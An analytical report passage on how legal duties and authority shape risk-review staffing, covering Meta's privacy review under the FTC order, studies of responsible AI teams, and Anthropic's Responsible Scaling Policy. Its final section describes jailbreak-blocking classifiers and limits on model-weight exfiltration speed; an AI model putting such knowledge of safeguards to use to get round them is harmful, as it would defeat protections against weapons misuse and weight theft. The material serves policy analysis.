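The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, first placed Facebook under an order in 2012, after accusing it of misleading users about who could see their data. The order called for a privacy programme and outside assessments, but PwC, the accounting firm that assessed the programme, found that Facebook had not properly vetted new products and features, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* (2019).

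In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a settlement with Facebook over charges that it had broken the first order, partly by sharing data with app developers against users' privacy settings. The company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, and to follow a stricter order for 20 years. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020.

The new order requires the company to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before putting it into effect, and to record the decisions in writing. Every quarter, compliance officers must send a report on these reviews to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the independent assessor, and to the FTC if it asks. The officers and Zuckerberg must also certify separately each quarter that the company is complying with the privacy programme. A false certification exposes them personally to civil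 and criminal penalties. A committee of independent directors approves the compliance officers, and only that committee can remove them.

Most of these provisions are about authority. They give compliance officers a protection that the process safety staff at BP never had, and they make it risky for a chief executive to stay ignorant. But the FTC's announcement mentions no minimum number of reviewers or minimum review time.

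The assessor, an outside firm that the FTC can approve or remove, examines the programme every two years. It must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. It reports to the directors' committee every quarter. On paper, these rules guard against one of the faults in the Nimrod's safety case, where people could mistake an adviser for an independent checker.

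### How a product passes through review

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* for 2024 describes the process. Before a launch, a group of privacy experts from different departments assesses the project and decides whether the product team must change anything. Lawyers advise on legal requirements. The reviewers work from eight internal principles, such as collecting the minimum amount of data and keeping it only as long as necessary. If the reviewers and the product team disagree, the dispute goes to senior product and policy managers and, if needed, to the chief executive. A later technical check establishes whether engineers built the safeguards they had agreed to.

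The work therefore extends well beyond the reviewers. Meta places privacy teams inside its product groups, and twice a year product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks planning privacy work, presumably alongside other tasks. Michel Protti, the Meta executive in charge of privacy and compliance for its products, recalls in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours on clerical work, collecting information and filling in standard forms, just to start a review. His role makes him a well-informed source but hardly a neutral one.

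### Staff, spending and the assessor's findings

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) reported that in May 2023 the company was reviewing an average of 1,200 products and features a month and had assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its infrastructure for data protection. Meta expected its spending on the privacy programme since 2019 to pass $5 billion by the end of that year. *Reflecting on Meta's $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (Protti, 2025) reported that by January 2025 the total had passed $8 billion, Meta was conducting an average of 1,400 reviews a month, and more than 3,000 employees supported the programme. If Meta calculated both totals in the same way, it spent roughly $3 billion in little more than a year.

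These numbers are large compared with those in the accident inquiries. Meta's 1,400 reviews a month come to 16,800 a year, or fewer than six for each of its 3,000 privacy employees, compared with at least 300 plant changes for each member of Texas City's process safety group. Meta's average understates the reviewers' workload, because many of those employees were building software, handling incidents or training colleagues instead of reviewing launches, and the published figures do not separate them from the reviewers. Still, Protti credits the 2019 settlement in large part for the programme, and it is hard to imagine Facebook building it in the 180 days it had without a settlement.

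Part of the effort went into proving that the programme worked. Meta counted more than 200,000 audit hours on the assessment under way in 2023, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. Rae and Provan would class this as activity that an organisation needs to convince outsiders. Such work may also uncover real faults, but we can't tell from the hours alone how much of it did.

The first assessment covered only the six months from October 2020 to April 2021. The consulting firm Protiviti carried it out and wrote a 230-page report. Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that "substantial additional work is required, and additional investments must be made". MLex, a news service on regulation, obtained a heavily redacted copy and reported that Facebook had also moved too slowly in several areas. Both sides quoted the report, since Protiviti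 had also credited the company with "extensive investments" and called the programme logical and appropriately comprehensive, as MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* recounts.

In May 2023 the FTC used the assessor's list of gaps to argue that Meta had failed to set up an effective programme. Meta called the action "a political stunt" and said the assessment described a programme in its infancy. The public version of the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* omits Protiviti's findings on privacy review itself, which would be the most useful evidence on staff attention. Meta (2024) filed an 847-page response, claiming in its headings that the review exceeds the order's requirements and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's growth, but nearly all the text beneath them is redacted. Outsiders therefore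 know that an assessor wanted more work and money put into the programme in 2021, but not whether reviewers lacked time or whether the later growth fixed the problem.

### From reviewers to questionnaires

In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new procedure, a product team completes a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risk areas and the requirements that apply. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects manually, such as when a project involves a new kind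 of risk or the team asks for more advice.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Decisions about users in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could help by reducing duplicated work, since people can only do so much in a given time. But she wanted humans to check the systems.

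Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room for some automation but warned that quality would suffer if the company pushed it too far. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch, among other measures. In its progress update, the company says privacy is "a core component" of engineers' performance evaluations. Meta could be using both measures, and under Holmström and Milgrom's model the outcome would then depend on which carries more weight.

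The process depends on sorting changes correctly between automatic and manual review. Suppose that 90 out of 1,800 changes a month raise a problem that no existing rule covers, and that product teams recognise 80 per cent of these and ask for a manual review. The other 18 get an automatic decision. If 90 per cent of all changes take the automatic route, there are 1,620 such decisions a month. An audit of a random 5 per cent would examine 81 of them and, on average, include fewer than one of the 18. Meta could do better by auditing the cases that look riskiest, but a team that has misunderstood its own project may also have given questionnaire answers that make it look ordinary.

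Automation could still let reviewers give more attention to the cases they keep. If the same reviewers handle a tenth of the cases, they have ten times as long for each. That gain disappears if the company cuts the number of reviewers in proportion, and Meta began cutting reviewers in October 2025.

### The cuts of October 2025 and the new Risk Review

The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation that month. Most of them reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks (at Meta, integrity includes matters such as violent content and falsehoods). Protti wrote in a memo to staff that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, which had made compliance more accurate. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division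 as Automation Expands Across Workforce* adds that the cuts also affected programme managers for product risk and a shared services group.

A hundred people would be about 3 per cent of the 3,000 whom Meta had counted in January, but they could be a large share of those who read project proposals, a number Meta's figures don't include. The memo gives automation as the reason, which is consistent with what the company had been building. The layoffs are equally consistent with a wish to save money. Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI division in the same week (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

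By March 2026 Meta had turned privacy review into a broader programme called Risk Review, which covers privacy, safety and security. In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most consequential problems. Protti wants a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". A later edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month, 50% more than in 2023, though the count may now include more kinds of review. The earlier edition opened with the $8 billion and the 3,000 people, but the later one says only that Meta has "invested significantly". The earlier edition also referred to a board committee for privacy and product compliance. The later one refers to an Audit & Privacy Committee whose duties include privacy "among other things", so directors' attention may also be spread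 over a longer agenda.

Meta's engineers make a better case for automation than its executives do. Many privacy reviews require every team to fill in a questionnaire and submit screenshots, which specialists then inspect. *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, 2026) argues that nobody would check whether software passes its tests this way, because a program can run the tests whenever an engineer changes the code. Meta now has about 500 privacy requirements, and automated checks cover roughly half of them. For example, a requirement might be that the company can delete a user's data on request, and a script can test whether all the relevant data are deletable.

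For requirements of this kind, the automated check tests compliance more directly than human review did, because a screenshot shows only what a team chose to capture. The time reviewers spent on screenshots was probably of little use. But a script cannot identify a feature that needs a requirement nobody has written yet. Meta sends such cases, including some AI products, to senior experts and then turns their decisions into requirements for future projects. The weak point is still judging whether a questionnaire describes a project fairly, and counts of requirements or scripts reveal little about how well Meta does this.

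The legal fight over the order is unresolved. In 2023 the FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta went to court to stop the FTC from changing the order and lost at first, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025 and sent the case back, according to the FTC (2026). Both sides filed new briefs between February and May 2026, and the government asked the court to reject Meta's motion, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). At a later hearing, Meta's lawyer argued that only the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

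Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported that, in a separate case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false statements about its privacy practices. The sum is five times the 2019 penalty. It gives Meta a reason to be careful about what it tells the public, but not necessarily a reason to give reviewers more time.

### How compliance becomes symbolic

The FTC's announcement requires a review of every change but does not require a person to conduct it. An instant decision by an AI system might therefore count as a review if it is recorded. If regulators and assessors accept such decisions, Meta will have helped define its own obligations.

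The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying this process in employment law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she examined how 346 organisations responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but did not specify precisely what an employer had to do. They regulated procedures more than results, and enforcement was weak. Employers created visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, that demonstrated good faith while leaving managers much freedom over whom they hired and promoted.

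In the later steps of the theory, personnel managers and lawyers spread the view that having such structures is what compliance means. Employers then point to the structures in court, and judges increasingly treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they work. Edelman and several colleagues found this growing deference in a 2011 study of more than a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. She called the result legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern. She did not think the structures were always empty, since an equal opportunity officer may take the job seriously and push for real change.

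Ari Waldman, an American law professor, applied the theory to privacy. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and other technologists about designing products, and lawyers about drafting privacy notices. The technologists described design work that barely considered privacy. Many understood privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and had little contact with their company's privacy staff. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman argued that companies leave the interpretation of privacy law to compliance staff and software vendors, who reduce it to checklists, assessments and records. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews with technology workers and internal documents, Waldman added that even employees who care about privacy can end up helping their employer collect data, because the employer shapes what they take privacy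 to mean.

This last finding matters for the claim about attention because a reviewer who thinks privacy means a clear notice will spend a spare hour improving the notice. The Nimrod's engineers had the same problem when they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

People who agree to be interviewed may be unusually frustrated, and their accounts cannot establish how common a practice is. Waldman's account also predates Meta's present system, so it cannot show that Meta's review is symbolic. Krieger's remark to NPR that some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks" is more direct evidence, but it is one former manager's recollection. Staff on AI ethics teams have made similar complaints to researchers.

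### Privacy officers with real influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley had reached a more hopeful conclusion. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers took part in strategic decisions, had access to senior executives, and placed privacy staff inside business units to influence products early. The book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) extended the research to five countries and found the most influential privacy officers in the United States and Germany, two countries with very different privacy laws.

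Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Edelman most sharply about vague law. Edelman argues that vagueness lets an organisation choose a meaning that suits it. Bamberger and Mulligan found that vagueness could strengthen American privacy officers, because executives who could not predict what the FTC would punish needed someone to interpret public expectations for them. They also found that detailed rules encouraged companies to treat privacy as filing the right documents.

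Both accounts may be right about different people. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to successful executives, who had some reason to believe they were influential, while Waldman spoke to people further down who built the products. A privacy officer can persuade a board without affecting the choices of an engineer who is about to launch a product. Meta has tried to influence those choices by placing privacy teams in product groups and writing rules into its code. It has also moved more of the initial judgement to product teams, which makes outside checks more important, as with the Ministry of Defence's project teams.

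The 2020 order leaves open what counts as an adequate review, which gives a strong privacy officer room to ask for more, and it adds the enforcement that was missing from the civil rights laws Edelman studied. But an assessor can more easily establish that Meta held and recorded 1,800 reviews than that the reviewers asked the right questions in each one.

### Privacy reviews and catastrophic-risk reviews

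The Meta case is fairly good evidence that a legal duty backed by personal liability can secure thousands of staff and billions of dollars for a particular kind of review. It is also relevant to the worry that such duties end in form-filling. The growing number of reviews clearly mattered, since Protti says that Meta needed "a solution fit for our scale". Yet Meta had nearly 76,000 employees in mid-2025 and could have hired more reviewers. Volume made human review slow and expensive, but automating it instead of expanding it was a commercial decision, so the company's priorities determined how scarce reviewers' attention was.

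There is much less evidence about catastrophic risk. Meta also develops advanced AI models, and the documents that NPR saw list AI safety among the sensitive areas in which Meta was considering automated reviews. Allyn and Bond do not say whether that meant tests for dangerous abilities or more everyday problems with chatbots, and they do not report that Meta went ahead. Meta's figures do not include the number of people who test for catastrophic risk, so they cannot show whether privacy work takes staff away from those tests.

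The new Risk Review creates a common channel, in Ocasio's sense, for privacy, safety and security. If the same experts handle all three, they would tend to put risks with a legal deadline ahead of those covered only by a voluntary policy. This is an inference from how the programme is organised, and Meta might well keep its testing of AI models entirely separate from the review. Laws that make frontier safety frameworks compulsory would also narrow the difference in priority.

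Volume is less of a problem for catastrophic-risk reviews, because a company releases a few major models a year rather than 1,800 changes a month. The pressure is more likely to come from the many smaller updates to a model after its release, any of which a busy team could declare too minor for a full assessment. Automation also helps less. Engineers can write a script that checks whether a company has deleted someone's data, because they know what deletion looks like. Turning an expert's judgement about one AI model into a standing requirement is riskier, because the next model may be dangerous in a way the expert had no reason to consider.

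## Responsible AI teams in technology companies

Responsible AI teams review a company's AI products for bias, misuse and other harms. Unlike Meta's privacy reviewers, whose work is backed by a government order, these teams have mostly worked without such legal support. Researchers have studied their working conditions more than those of any other group of AI reviewers, largely by interviewing them. The evidence therefore includes team members' own accounts of time and staffing, but there is less evidence on whether more of either would have made products safer.

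### What 161 studies report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. They included studies that gathered evidence from people who work on AI in industry, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. All nine reviewers had published such studies, and five work at Microsoft, so they know the field well but are not detached from it.

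More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe severely understaffed teams that lack designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users. Companies tend to assign engineers to the core model instead, and reviewers have to work within timelines and budgets that product teams set. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, participants said that short deadlines had limited them to surface-level checks for bias instead of the deeper analyses they could have done.

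More than 120 studies also find that people assigned to responsible AI work lack expertise or training. There are only 161 studies in total, so at least 81 must report both problems. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the results to justify their model. An extra week would not have corrected that mistake. By the test for a binding constraint, time and knowledge often limit this work together.

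These counts measure how often researchers encountered a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only two used controlled experiments. The literature is therefore good evidence of what staff believe is holding them back, but poor evidence of what would happen if a company removed the obstacle. Someone who lost an argument with a product manager may remember the obstacle as a lack of time, or the reverse.

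Conditions have improved. Early studies describe fairness tests that individual enthusiasts improvised, sometimes after "water cooler conversations". Studies since 2023 more often find established procedures and dedicated roles, and some companies now count good documentation towards staff performance targets. Responsible AI still has far fewer staff than core development. Four studies asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues attribute this to existing privacy law, and the ranking fits the idea that legal duties attract attention first.

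### Reviewers who cannot delay a launch

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observing talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

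The ethics workers found most colleagues friendly to their aims, but product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates. Product teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when changing direction would have meant missing the launch date. Participants wanted executives to give ethics work both attention and authority by requiring earlier reviews, providing people and time for tasks such as relabelling data, and letting ethics staff order changes before a launch.

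Company metrics made this worse. Promotions depended on figures such as revenue and monthly users, while ethics workers had to prove with numbers that a harm existed. One intern had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose a platform more money than slowing it down, but never saw evidence strong enough to convince the company. Ethics workers also had no formal power, so they relied on personal contacts, which frequent reorganisations broke up. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

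A director whom the researchers call Siva told them that small teams could not possibly audit all of a company's products. But Siva had never consulted the company's fairness team, and a larger team would not have changed that. Siva said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at the company, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, and a team might be unknown because it is too small to reach people or because nobody has to consult it.

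Other evidence points more clearly to a lack of authority. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president was willing to back the team when it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out, so a lack of time had not kept those auditors from reaching a conclusion.

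### Burnout among reviewers

Many of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review attribute burnout to staff shortages, which lead people to take on work beyond their formal roles to keep reviews going. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a different cause. The practitioners interviewed for it spoke of "ethical fatigue", the strain of staying morally committed in a workplace that undervalues ethical goals or pursues them for show. One described "talking about values in a space that only measures output". Women and members of racial minorities reported additional strain when they had to represent everyone missing from the team.

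Dave, the pseudonym of a participant in Ali and colleagues' study, started the AI ethics work at a company and later left. He expected that if a serious problem appeared just before a launch, he would have to raise the alarm with no protection and too little seniority to make the decision. Hiring more reviewers would have spread his workload but left each reviewer in the same position.

Burnout is a poor guide to whether a responsible AI team is short of attention or authority, because it can result from too much work or from work that changes nothing, and the same person may suffer from both. Either way, it probably reduces the attention available later, since specialists who leave take their contacts and knowledge of the company's systems with them. Low authority can therefore lead to a shortage of experienced staff.

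### How teams win influence

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports on interviews held between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half of the participants worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell software or services to businesses.

The participants had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. A fix may require removing a feature or delaying the launch, while measurement doesn't disrupt anyone's work. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but had a harder time getting anyone to act on the results. An applied scientist who joined a major product launch three months before the release date recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best," even though the company had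 well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Two participants said that people at their companies had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI launches, but that fixing them had not been a priority. This is strong evidence that reviewers' attention was not the limit in those cases, because more reviewing could only have found the same problems again. Engineers might still have been too busy to fix them, but managers had decided what the engineers worked on.

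The teams used three arguments to get products changed. The most effective was that the law required the change. One participant said that a single lawyer who says this can override any amount of disagreement among executives. The second argument was product quality. Some participants adopted the product teams' language and measures to avoid arguments about values, while others sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works well for its users. The third was a crisis, such as bad press or an election, during which managers let the teams make much heavier changes to a model than usual.

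Crises come close to a natural experiment. The same specialists, with no more time than before, suddenly changed products because managers gave them the power to do so. If their time had been the only limit, this power would have achieved little. But a crisis also makes executives focus on the problem, and their focus is part of organisational attention. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the specialists' new authority from that of executives' attention.

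The legal argument had a drawback. A few participants said that compliance had taken over a significant part of their team's goals, leaving too few resources for work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control. One had worked on explainability before the team switched to compliance. This is the closest any of these studies comes to supporting the second part of the claim about AI companies, since a legally required duty displaced other reviews within the same team. However, only a few people reported this, and none of the displaced work they described concerned catastrophic risk.

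Ahlawat and colleagues also show that weak authority uses up staff attention. Because product teams had no duty to share their plans, ethics staff spent much of their time cultivating contacts, giving workshops and looking for someone willing to let them examine a product, which left them less time to measure and reduce harm. Requiring product teams to bring their plans to the reviewers would have freed some of this time without new hires.

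### What developers do with the requirements

Even well-supported reviewers can fail if developers don't engage. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team actively coached developers, explained its procedures clearly and provided good training materials, but with minimal effect. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately answered that the project had none. More reviewers would hardly have helped, because the developers were not giving the subject their attention. It is unclear from the observations whether they were too busy or thought it irrelevant.

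Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried to gain developers' support at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of them spent 90 minutes working through 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. Management thought it could spare no more staff time than that. The company's products were not in the high-risk category, which faces the Act's strictest rules, but management wanted to prepare. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer and so had a stake in the result, though an outside researcher helped run the session.

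The participants placed each requirement on a chart of effort against impact. They welcomed the duty to keep logs because they already wanted a tool to trace errors that customers reported. They found they already met the duty to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system. But they rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little impact. Developers called the value of documentation beyond compliance "negligible". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that developers took requirements seriously when these helped users or the developers themselves, but saw those that mainly helped auditors as box-ticking.

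The developers may have underestimated the value of documentation. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had come across models that nobody at the company fully understood, because the original developers had left. Records that seem pointless to the people who build a system can save a later reviewer weeks of work, and may be the only way for an outsider to check what the company did.

After the workshop, seven of the eight people surveyed agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. Few studies measure this competition so directly, but eight people answering a colleague's survey is weak evidence. The survey also compared governance only with product work, so it doesn't show whether one kind of safety review takes time from another.

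### A model of proxy compliance

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) use game theory to show how good paperwork can coexist with weak risk reduction even when nobody is short of time. Their mathematical model is related to the theory of symbolic compliance.

The model has a vendor that sells an AI system, a deployer that uses it, and a regulator. The vendor chooses its auditability t, meaning how open the system is to inspection, and its mitigation e, meaning how much it does to reduce harm. The deployer can see both, but buys the system whenever t reaches a required minimum. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. The regulator can penalise the vendor for harm only if there is usable evidence. The main relationships are:

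chance of harm = θ − e

chance of evidence: p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

vendor's expected penalty = λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)

θ is the risk without mitigation, α and β describe how much auditability and monitoring help produce evidence, and λF is the scale of the penalty. Δ is scrutiny by independent auditors whose access the vendor does not control.

The vendor stops at the minimum level of openness, t, because going further would win no more customers, cost money, and create evidence that a regulator could use against it. Mitigation is also costly, and benefits the vendor only as far as it lowers the expected penalty. The deployer could push for more by monitoring closely, but if switching suppliers is expensive, it gains little from finding a fault. It therefore monitors less, evidence becomes rarer, and the vendor mitigates less. The vendor ends up meeting the visible requirement but reducing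 harm by less than would be best for society, an outcome Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

In their worked example, the risk without mitigation is 60 per cent, the minimum auditability is 0.2, and most other parameters equal 1:

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent scrutiny (Δ) | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 37% |
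| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0% |

In the model, independent audit increases mitigation more than any other measure. In this example, a Δ of about 0.42 would remove the harm completely, however hard it was to switch, but an audit that the vendor has captured would add almost nothing to Δ. Mandatory incident reports also increase mitigation by giving the regulator another source of evidence, as does liability for the harm itself, which works even when the vendor controls most of the evidence.

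The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Part of the model's result also follows directly from its assumption that the deployer can see mitigation but ignores it when deciding whether to buy. If customers paid more for a safer system, the vendor would have a reason to do more than the minimum.

The model describes relations between organisations and does not include staff hours, so it can show that box-ticking occurs even without a shortage of attention, but not that attention is irrelevant. In the model's high lock-in example, halving the cost of mitigation would lower the chance of harm to about 19 per cent, a bigger improvement than easier switching brings. Where experts' time makes up much of that cost, having more experts would lead even a vendor with unchanged motives to do more mitigation.

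Similar reasoning may apply within a company, although Burnat and Davidson do not model this. A product team that needs a completed assessment to launch has reason to do no more than complete it. Reviewers who cannot delay the launch, like the locked-in deployer, gain little by looking harder. Giving them the authority to delay it might therefore also lead them to use their time better.

### Whether short staffing is only a symptom

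A company chooses how many reviewers to employ, so their overwork may only reflect its priorities. Much of the evidence supports this explanation. Deng and colleagues report that leaders direct hiring towards products. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews, and one company laid off a senior AI ethics employee while informally asking a volunteer to continue some of the work. Some companies nevertheless had whole teams working on legally required documentation and on fairness in advertising, so they could evidently find staff when the law gave them a reason to.

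The objection is weaker for small companies. Deng and colleagues find that start-ups have more trouble than large firms supporting this work because they are struggling to survive. A firm with ten developers cannot set up a review department, even if its founders care about the work.

More staff can also partly make up for a lack of authority. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend giving ethics teams their own engineers, because product teams cooperate more readily when someone else does the work. More staff time could then change a product without giving the ethics team more formal power. The recommendation is based on interviews, and the researchers did not test it by adding engineers to some teams and not to others.

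Where management's priorities cause the shortage, a one-off increase in staff will probably not last, because the same managers can later cut the posts or reassign the new people.

### From bias reviews to catastrophic risk

Most participants in these studies did not work on catastrophic risk at companies developing the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues note that most of the research concerns older kinds of machine learning, and they call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The findings are therefore only indirect evidence about the people who review catastrophic risks at those companies.

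The arguments that helped ethics teams would probably help those reviewers less. A model's refusal to help someone make a pathogen doesn't improve the product for ordinary customers, so an appeal to product quality has little force. Reviewers can't wait for a crisis to win support if the crisis is the catastrophe they are trying to prevent, although a near miss might help their case. That leaves appeals to the law and the company's own rules. A frontier safety framework can give reviewers a formal role in the launch decision, which few of the ethics workers interviewed in 2023 had. The value of that role depends partly on whether the company follows the framework when it would delay a launch, and whether reviewers have enough time with the model to reach a judgement.

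## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its effect on staff priorities

Anthropic's staff have worked under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since 2023, longer than anyone else in the industry has worked under a frontier safety framework. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), arguing that the old policy got difficult safety work done but also pulled effort away from work that may have mattered more.

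Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic full time since January 2025, mainly on this policy, so he saw its effects firsthand. He writes for himself, not the company. He has an interest in the matter, because he had pushed for the change for about a year and it freed his employer from burdensome obligations. His testimony is most credible where it conflicts with that interest, as when he describes how much the old policy achieved.

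### How the first version worked

The original RSP consisted largely of if-then commitments. It set capability thresholds and matched them with groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

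*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 text made an exception allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

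Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He hoped they would work as a "forcing function". Once a company had publicly said that safe development required a certain safeguard, it would be embarrassed not to have the safeguard in time, so people would hurry to build it. He also hoped that governments would later turn these practices into law. In Ocasio's terms, a forcing function changes the rules of the game, because people now get credit for working on the safeguard and can be asked to give it time they would otherwise spend elsewhere.

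### What the ASL-3 standard required

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky recalls that it did so because it no longer had a convincing argument that there was little danger of its models helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's report on the activation describes deployment safeguards, which restrict what users can get from a model, and security measures, which protect the model's weights from non-state attackers.

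The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic's plan focuses on universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. More powerful classifiers search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Some users can use models without the filters.

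For security, the company required two people to authorise certain actions, controlled which software could run on staff computers, and limited how fast data could leave its systems. The last measure works because a model's weights are a very large file. If they take up one terabyte, an intruder who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours to steal them. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes almost 12 days, which gives the security team more time to notice it.

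This work involved much of the company. Anthropic's October 2024 plans list 17 areas of security work, from buying computers directly from vetted manufacturers to sweeping offices for listening devices. According to Karnofsky, people had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep them cheap to run, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies offering the models ran the same classifiers.

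Staff disagreed about how demanding the security standard was. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others had a lower bar in mind. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard, where it had previously excluded only those working for a state. It argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but the company made it in the same month it had to meet the standard.

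### Work that the policy got done

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the Responsible Scaling Policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. It was harder to get help from people in many departments, who were busy and had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Because of the policy, they all knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to making the models resistant to jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, took part in decisions that affected this goal and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky suspects that without the policy, some people would have prioritized the goal and others would not, and the defences would have stayed weak because they depend on so many things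 going right.

Writing the public report on ASL-3 was also useful because staff had to collect information from across the company, which showed them where the defences were weakest. When someone later proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. The Nimrod's safety case was a similar document, but nobody used it to question a decision once it was finished.

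This is fairly direct evidence that attention had been scarce. Anthropic had the money and the researchers before the policy made jailbreaks a priority, but it lacked simultaneous effort from people who had other work to do. The policy also gave the people who wanted that effort the backing of senior management, so the gain may have come from authority as much as from attention. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth the energy it took.

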